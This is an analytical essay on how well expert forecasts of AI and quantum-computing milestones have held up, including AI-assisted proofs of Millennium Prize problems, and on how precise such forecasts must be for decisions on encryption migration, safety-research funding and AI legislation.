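Most AI forecasts that have come due are about test scores. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes forecasts of a much more ambitious achievement, AI solving or substantially assisting in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey, which collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

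| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Forecasters who gave low estimates argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, which systems like the existing ones could not produce. Several thought an entirely new architecture would be necessary. Forecasters who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems.

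The first solution took twenty months and came from a competitor. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The work took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

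On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

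AI solved two Millennium problems within fifteen months of the survey, but LEAP's question is still officially open because of its resolution rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. AI counts as having substantially assisted only if a panel of five specialists agrees that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

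Mayland noticed that anyone hoping to meet the 2027 deadline would have had to publish by the end of 2025. He therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled. In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described Alpöge's announcement as a moment of enormous historic significance, but added that human understanding would be hard to reach and that the Institute would not hurry its evaluation. That evaluation may well be slow. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The award for the only earlier solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication.

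The next table gives Brier scores for the median expert and for Mayland, averaged over the three deadlines. The dates of acceptance are examples.

| What counts as the event | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Median expert | Mayland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A checked proof exists (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| The Clay Institute accepts a solution in 2029 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
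| The Clay Institute accepts a solution in 2033 | No | No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Someone who had answered 50% each time would score 0.25. The median expert's same three answers are much worse than that, about as good, or excellent, depending on what counts as success and how long a committee takes to decide. The 10% forecast for 2027 was too high under the official rules, but far too low as a forecast of what AI would be able to do by then.

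The second kind of error is the one that matters for AI timelines. For a single event, an arrival is also strong evidence, because it separates forecasters much faster than a non-arrival does. The top tenth of experts had given at least 44.5% for 2027, and the bottom quarter had given 3% or less. If the forecasts are judged by whether a proof exists, the outcome favours the first group over the second by about 15 to 1, whereas five years without a CRQC favoured one quantum expert over another by only 1.04 to 1. The 15 to 1 ratio overstates the case for the high forecasters, because many of the low ones knew about the two-year rule and mentioned it in their written reasons.

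As with AGI, the organisers could have asked one question about the event, a computer-checked proof, and another about the committee's verdict on it. A question on the website Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), was even stricter than LEAP's. It required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so his proof probably wouldn't meet the independence condition.

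### Dates that AI researchers gave in 2016

The first AI Impacts survey is now ten years old, so some of its forecast dates have passed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and language models could do this by 2023. Their forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. They typically expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, around 2050. AI reached gold-medal level at the school mathematics olympiad in 2025 and has since solved problems far harder than any in a contest.

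The survey's respondents seem to have been too optimistic about robots. They expected a machine to fold laundry to the survey's standard by about 2022, but no robot could do so then. The survey would also count the task as achieved if a laboratory could have managed it with a year's effort. One might have, but several groups had already been working on laundry for years.

As in the tournament, progress in these examples was faster than forecasters expected where software was enough and slower where someone had to build equipment. A few milestones can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that applying the same correction to every date in the survey would make some dates less accurate.

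### Forecasters who were about right

Not all forecasters underestimate AI. The newsletter AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most came from its readership and its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 forecast by AI researchers in the 2023 survey, so this group seemed more likely than most to expect too much. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include the results of OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a record.

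| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

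The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The median forecast was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because the scores might look alarming.

Several differences could explain why this group did better than the people in the 2022 tournament. They forecast one year ahead instead of up to three, and most had some professional or academic experience in AI. They also answered after the first "reasoning" models had appeared, so they could already see much of one big jump in performance. o3 alone had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The comparison suggests that forecasters can do well while a known trend continues and poorly when a new kind of model breaks it.

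They did less well on events outside the tests. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer.)

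Real-world effects were harder to predict, and forecasters erred in both directions. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers' baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

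People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as people who expected it later, whose slight advantage was not statistically significant. This weakens the hope that a few years of benchmark results will show whose timelines are right. People with short timelines did tend to forecast higher scores, but some people with long timelines expect scores to rise just as quickly and doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several more decades. They differ largely on how much we can learn from benchmarks about how far away HLMI is, a disagreement that benchmark scores won't settle.

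### Energy costs as a comparison

Energy technologies have a longer forecasting record than AI, because engineers have forecast their costs for decades and prices are easy to look up. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) studied six technologies that had both expert forecasts and good price histories. They compared the costs in 2019 with what experts had predicted and with what simple statistical models would have predicted from the earlier data.

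The models did better than the experts. They extended past trends, either over time or as a function of how much of the technology people had already produced. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the models. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably because government policy and growing markets changed the whole sector.

This record supports two of the lessons from AI: trend lines are hard to beat, and specialists can all predict progress that is too slow for the same reason. But in the 2022 hydrogen forecasts, specialists predicted progress that was too fast. They may have overreacted to years of hearing that experts had missed the fall in solar prices, and expected the same to happen with hydrogen. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a similar overreaction could happen in AI.

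### Whether to bring the distant dates forward

Forecasters have been too slow before, but we can't correct the AI surveys by simply dividing their predicted wait for HLMI by how many times too long an earlier predicted wait was. A straight line through LEAP's medians for the Millennium problem reaches even odds in mid-2038, almost thirteen years after the survey. The first solution took one year, so the predicted wait was almost thirteen times too long. The 2023 survey put even odds of HLMI about 24 years away. Dividing that by thirteen gives a date in 2025, which has passed without HLMI.

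Unlike the events that came early, HLMI requires machines to master every task, including the slowest. A model can win a medal in mathematics while it is still bad at everything else. Physical work has lagged in the few forecasts that have come due. If researchers predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and too early for physical tasks such as laundry, their date for HLMI could be wrong in either direction.

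Researchers have also already made some correction themselves. Their HLMI date shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and some of that shift was surely a response to having been surprised. Someone who now moves the 2023 date earlier because of test scores from that period would be counting the same evidence twice. This doesn't apply to results from after the 2023 survey, such as the two proofs.

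Some correction still seems reasonable, because the errors on software and mathematics were large and mostly in one direction. A reader can include it as one possibility among several. Suppose she thinks there is a one-third chance that researchers are slow about everything, so that the true waits are half as long as they said, and a two-thirds chance that the survey needs no correction. A straight line between the survey's 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 gives about 26% by 2035. If the waits are halved, the curve reaches 50% in 2035. Her own probability is then

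1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 26% = 34%.

That is a noticeable change, though much smaller than the individual surprises would suggest. It depends entirely on the one-third, which is a judgment about whether mathematics is typical of other work. The case for a larger correction is much stronger for events that need only software and have a measured trend. The experts' date of 2030 for an 8-hour time horizon is a good candidate for such a correction.

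The quantum record is no basis for moving the panel's dates earlier or later, because no arrival has yet shown whether those dates are too early or too late. For both quantum computing and AI, organisers should publish the experts' answers uncorrected and label any adjusted curve as their own. Otherwise, if a respondent has already allowed for past surprises, the organisers will correct her answer a second time without her knowledge.

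More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome 1.09 times the probability that the experts gave it, and if he has, the experts will have given it 9 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

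## What the estimates are used for, and how precise they must be

A forecast can be precise enough for one decision but nearly useless for another. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 million if a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arrives within 10 years. The 2025 survey's range for that probability is 28–49%, so the break-even price is anywhere from $280,000 to $490,000, which hardly helps the insurer set a price. But a bank deciding whether to start replacing its encryption may make the same choice at 28% as at 49%.

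### The Mosca inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put the bank's problem as an inequality between three periods: the shelf life of its data, x, the migration time, y, and the time until a CRQC exists, z. The data are at risk if

x + y > z.

The bank adds the two periods because it will keep sending messages under the old encryption until the migration ends, y years from now, and the last of those messages must stay secret for another x years.

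Take data with a shelf life of 7 years on a system that takes 8 years to migrate. According to the 2024 update of a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, a CRQC is likely within 16 years, or by 2040. If the bank uses 16 for z, the sum of 15 is smaller and the data seem safe. But the machine could easily come sooner. With an arrival distribution F, where F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, the bank can calculate its risk without choosing a date:

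probability of exposure = F(x + y) = F(15).

That was 39–62% in the 2024 survey, and Mosca and Piani put it at 51–70% in the 2025 edition.

These figures apply to the last messages sent before the switch. A message copied today will matter for only 7 more years, and a straight line between the 2024 averages gives an 11–22% probability that an attacker will be able to read it in that time. Migration can't protect messages that have already been copied, but each year of delay adds more messages, at a higher risk than the earlier ones.

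### Why the width of the range matters little to the bank

In general, an action is worth taking if

p × e × L > C,

where p is the probability of the event, e is the chance that the action prevents the harm, L is the loss and C is the cost of acting. For post-quantum encryption, e is high as long as the new codes hold. C is also smaller than the full price of migration, because the bank will have to migrate sooner or later anyway. What it can choose is whether to start now or, say, in five years.

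Waiting five years would raise the risk to the last messages from the 15-year probability to the 20-year one. On the 2024 figures, the risk would rise from 39% to 60% on the pessimistic curve, or from 62% to 82% on the optimistic one, which is about 20 percentage points either way. Suppose migration costs $10 million and the bank can earn 5% a year on unspent money. Waiting then saves about $2.2 million in today's money, so starting now is better if exposure would cost the bank more than about $10 million on the pessimistic curve, or $11 million on the optimistic one. Discounting the loss, which lies well over a decade away, would more than double both figures but leave them close together. The bank's break-even loss therefore differs by only about a tenth between the two curves, although they are 23 points apart at 15 years.

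Gupta et al. measure the harm from delaying migration differently, as the share of the secrecy period during which data are exposed. For data that must stay secret for 10 years and a migration that takes six years, they calculate that starting in 2030 instead of 2026 raises the expected share from 37% to 54%.

Ivezic thinks the difference between 28% and 49% is irrelevant in practice. He argues that a security chief who heard that the company firewall had a 28% chance of becoming useless by 2036 would not wait until 2035 to replace it. This argument is persuasive for a bank with long-lived secrets, but less so for a shop whose payment records need to stay secret for one year and whose systems take four years to migrate. The shop's exposure is the five-year probability, which was estimated at 5–14% in 2024. If the shop acts only on risks above 10%, it would act at the top of that range but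 not at the bottom.

Migrating early also carries some risk. A badly configured system can keep running with weaker security than before, and Mosca and Piani warn that hasty migrations in a crisis add further risks. The new codes might also have flaws. Engineers can make early migration much less vulnerable to such flaws by using a hybrid, which combines an old code and a new one so that an attacker must break both. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, assumes for illustration that the new code has a 3% chance of failing within five years and the old code 5%. If the failures are independent, the hybrid has a 0.15% chance of failing in that time.

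Analysts still disagree about when to migrate. According to *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), Baradziej compared four kinds of timing model and traced their different recommendations to three choices: how the model represents the CRQC's arrival, what discount rate it applies, and whether it counts the interception of data as a harm when it happens or only once someone can read the data. A better survey would help with only the first.

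### Where the government deadlines come from

Governments have set dates for the move to post-quantum encryption, but mostly not by reading them off an expert survey.

| | Most important systems | Other systems | Reasons given for the dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2026 | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for signatures | No general date | The quantum threat in general terms, with no survey or probability |
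| European Union, 2025 | End of 2030 | End of 2035, as far as feasible | A German study, the length of migration, and American and British targets |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 2031 | 2035 | The time needed for standards and products |

The American dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June that covers the most valuable and sensitive federal systems. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST followed in October with guidance on which of these systems to move first. The executive order gives no reason for putting key exchange a year ahead of signatures, but the sequence makes sense under Mosca's inequality. An attacker can store a message and decrypt it later, whereas forging a signature to break into a system requires a working quantum computer at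 the time, so x is close to zero for most signatures.

*Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* bases the British dates on the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that ten years is long enough for standards to appear and for products that use them to spread. The Centre expects large organisations to need two to three years just to find out what they have and draw up a plan.

The NIS Cooperation Group's *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) quotes the quantum survey's 2024 estimate of 19–34% within a decade but bases its timeline on the German study instead. The group, which brings together the EU's member states, treats data as high-risk if their disclosure ten or more years from now would still cause serious damage. Its deadline for protecting such data is the end of 2030. Data sent then that must stay secret for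 ten years need protection until the end of 2040, when the German study's 16 years run out. The study's shorter possible wait of 10 years would have put the deadline in 2024, before the roadmap came out. The group concedes that 2030 may not always be soon enough.

The survey can at least show how much risk remains under a given deadline. *GAUGE* assumes that organisations finish migrating in 2038, three years after the 2035 deadline, so data that must stay secret for 5 years are at risk until 2043, and data that must stay secret for 30 years are at risk until 2068. It gives probabilities of 18% and 83% for a CRQC by those dates, citing the Global Risk Institute's survey for both. The 18% looks far too low, since a straight line between the survey's 2024 averages gives 56–78% by 2043. With either figure, a single deadline leaves the longest-lived secrets at much greater risk, so their owners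 should migrate first.

An error of 20 percentage points in the survey probably wouldn't have changed any of these dates much, since they depend heavily on how fast organisations can move. The deadlines may also influence banks more than the probabilities do. In interviews for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025*, mainly with executives at financial institutions, all the interviewees agreed that clear directives from regulators would trigger immediate action.

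### Which AI decisions depend on the date

The gap between AI forecasts is wider than the quantum range. The 2026 medians from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) imply about a 20% chance that a majority of the panel will recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2039. But half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. A decision-maker may therefore have to plan without knowing whether the chance of such a system within 10 years is nearer 20% or 50%.

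The difference between a 20% and a 50% chance within 10 years hardly matters to a grant-maker deciding whether to support AI safety research at all. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the subject should be a priority. He relied on a very loose forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Both 20% and 50% within 10 years are well above his figure. The research was meant to find a remedy that did not yet exist, and starting too early would have wasted little besides the researchers' time. AI researchers seem to agree about the priority, even though they disagree about the date. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 70% thought that safety research should have a higher priority than it had.

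Choosing which research to fund is harder. Toby Ord, a philosopher, pointed out in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people working long before a threat arrives often can't tell what form it will take. He argued for setting a direction and training more people early, and leaving work on specific problems until later. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) what developers should do if AGI is only a few years away. He concentrated on measures that need no scientific breakthrough, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring their written reasoning.

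Suppose a funder must choose between monitoring tools that will be ready soon and a theoretical programme that takes 10 years. The tools have a value of 1. The theory is worth r if it is finished before AGI arrives and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is r × (1 − p), where p is the chance of AGI within 10 years. The theory is the better choice if r is above 1.25 when p is 20%, or above 2 when p is 50%. A funder who thinks r is 1.5 should therefore fund the theory if p is 20% and the tools if p is 50%.

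A funder with enough money for both can use a much less precise estimate. Suppose r is 2 and the value of each programme grows with the square root of its budget, so that the first million does more good than the tenth. The best share for the theory is then 72% if p is 20%, and 50% if p is 50%. If the funder plans on one of these probabilities and the other is correct, it loses only about 3% of the value. A student choosing between a long doctorate and a job at a laboratory can't divide a career so easily, and has more reason to want a precise estimate.

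### How soon to legislate

Some AI laws make sense under almost any timeline. A rule that companies must report dangerous incidents imposes little burden, and regulators can learn from the reports even if AGI is 30 years away. The NIS Cooperation Group calls many of its steps "no-regret" moves for the same reason. An inventory of an organization's encryption, for example, improves security whether or not a quantum computer ever arrives.

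A strict licensing system for large models, by contrast, could delay useful products for years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, and think drastic measures to control superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

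Whether the date matters to a decision about licensing depends on what licensing would cost, how much damage it could prevent, and how likely it is to work. Suppose licensing would cost $40 billion and AGI without it would cause $1 trillion of damage. If licensing were sure to prevent the damage, it would be worthwhile at any probability of AGI above 4%, so estimates of 20% and 50% would lead to the same decision. But nobody has a tested set of rules for making AGI safe. If licensing had only a 10% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 40%, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions. Someone who thinks the damage could be far greater than $1 trillion would still legislate at 20%. The disagreement would then be at least as much about the damage and whether licensing would work as about the date.

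A legislator also needs a different timeframe from the bank's. If a law takes two years to pass and its regulator takes three more to hire staff and write rules, the law will be late if AGI arrives within five years. In Mosca's inequality, those five years are y, and there is no shelf life to add. The ten-year probability is little help in estimating this risk, since a 50% chance within 10 years could mean a 5% or a 40% chance within five.

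Legislation can also change the arrival date. A respondent who says "20% within 10 years" may be assuming that governments will slow AI down, and a legislator who sees less need to act after reading that figure would undermine that assumption. Organisers should ask for the probability assuming no new restrictions are passed, and perhaps again assuming a particular law is in place.

### When any substantial probability is enough

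Many people in the quantum field think the exact probability hardly matters once it is substantial. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* argues this from Mosca's inequality, which it considers useful even when nobody knows z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption. It also notes that Google has moved its migration goal from 2030 to 2029. Karnofsky argues similarly for funding AI safety.

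The argument is weaker for AI because people who agree that they should act now may want to do different things. For a bank, acting means installing codes that NIST has already published. A government that expects AGI in three years might work closely with the few companies able to build it, while one that expects AGI in 20 years might train regulators and negotiate a treaty. A government can do some of each, but money and political support are limited, and legislators who pass severe restrictions ten years too early may find it harder to get support when they need it.

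Legislators can rely less on an estimated arrival date by passing a law now that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability. That level must be low enough to leave regulators time to prepare. If METR's task time horizon doubles every seven months, a regulator that needs three years to prepare must start when the horizon is about a 35th of the level that worries it. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, the regulator must start at less than a thousandth of that level. Legislators therefore still need to know how fast AI is improving and which level is dangerous, even though they don't have to guess when AGI will arrive.

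An AI survey as coarse as the quantum one would therefore be good enough for deciding whether to fund safety research, dividing a large research budget, and passing cheap laws such as incident reporting. It would be too coarse for choosing a single ten-year programme or timing a costly licensing system, at least where the threshold falls between 20% and 50%. Narrower bins would help a little with those decisions, but a legislator would gain more from a five-year estimate and better evidence that licensing works.
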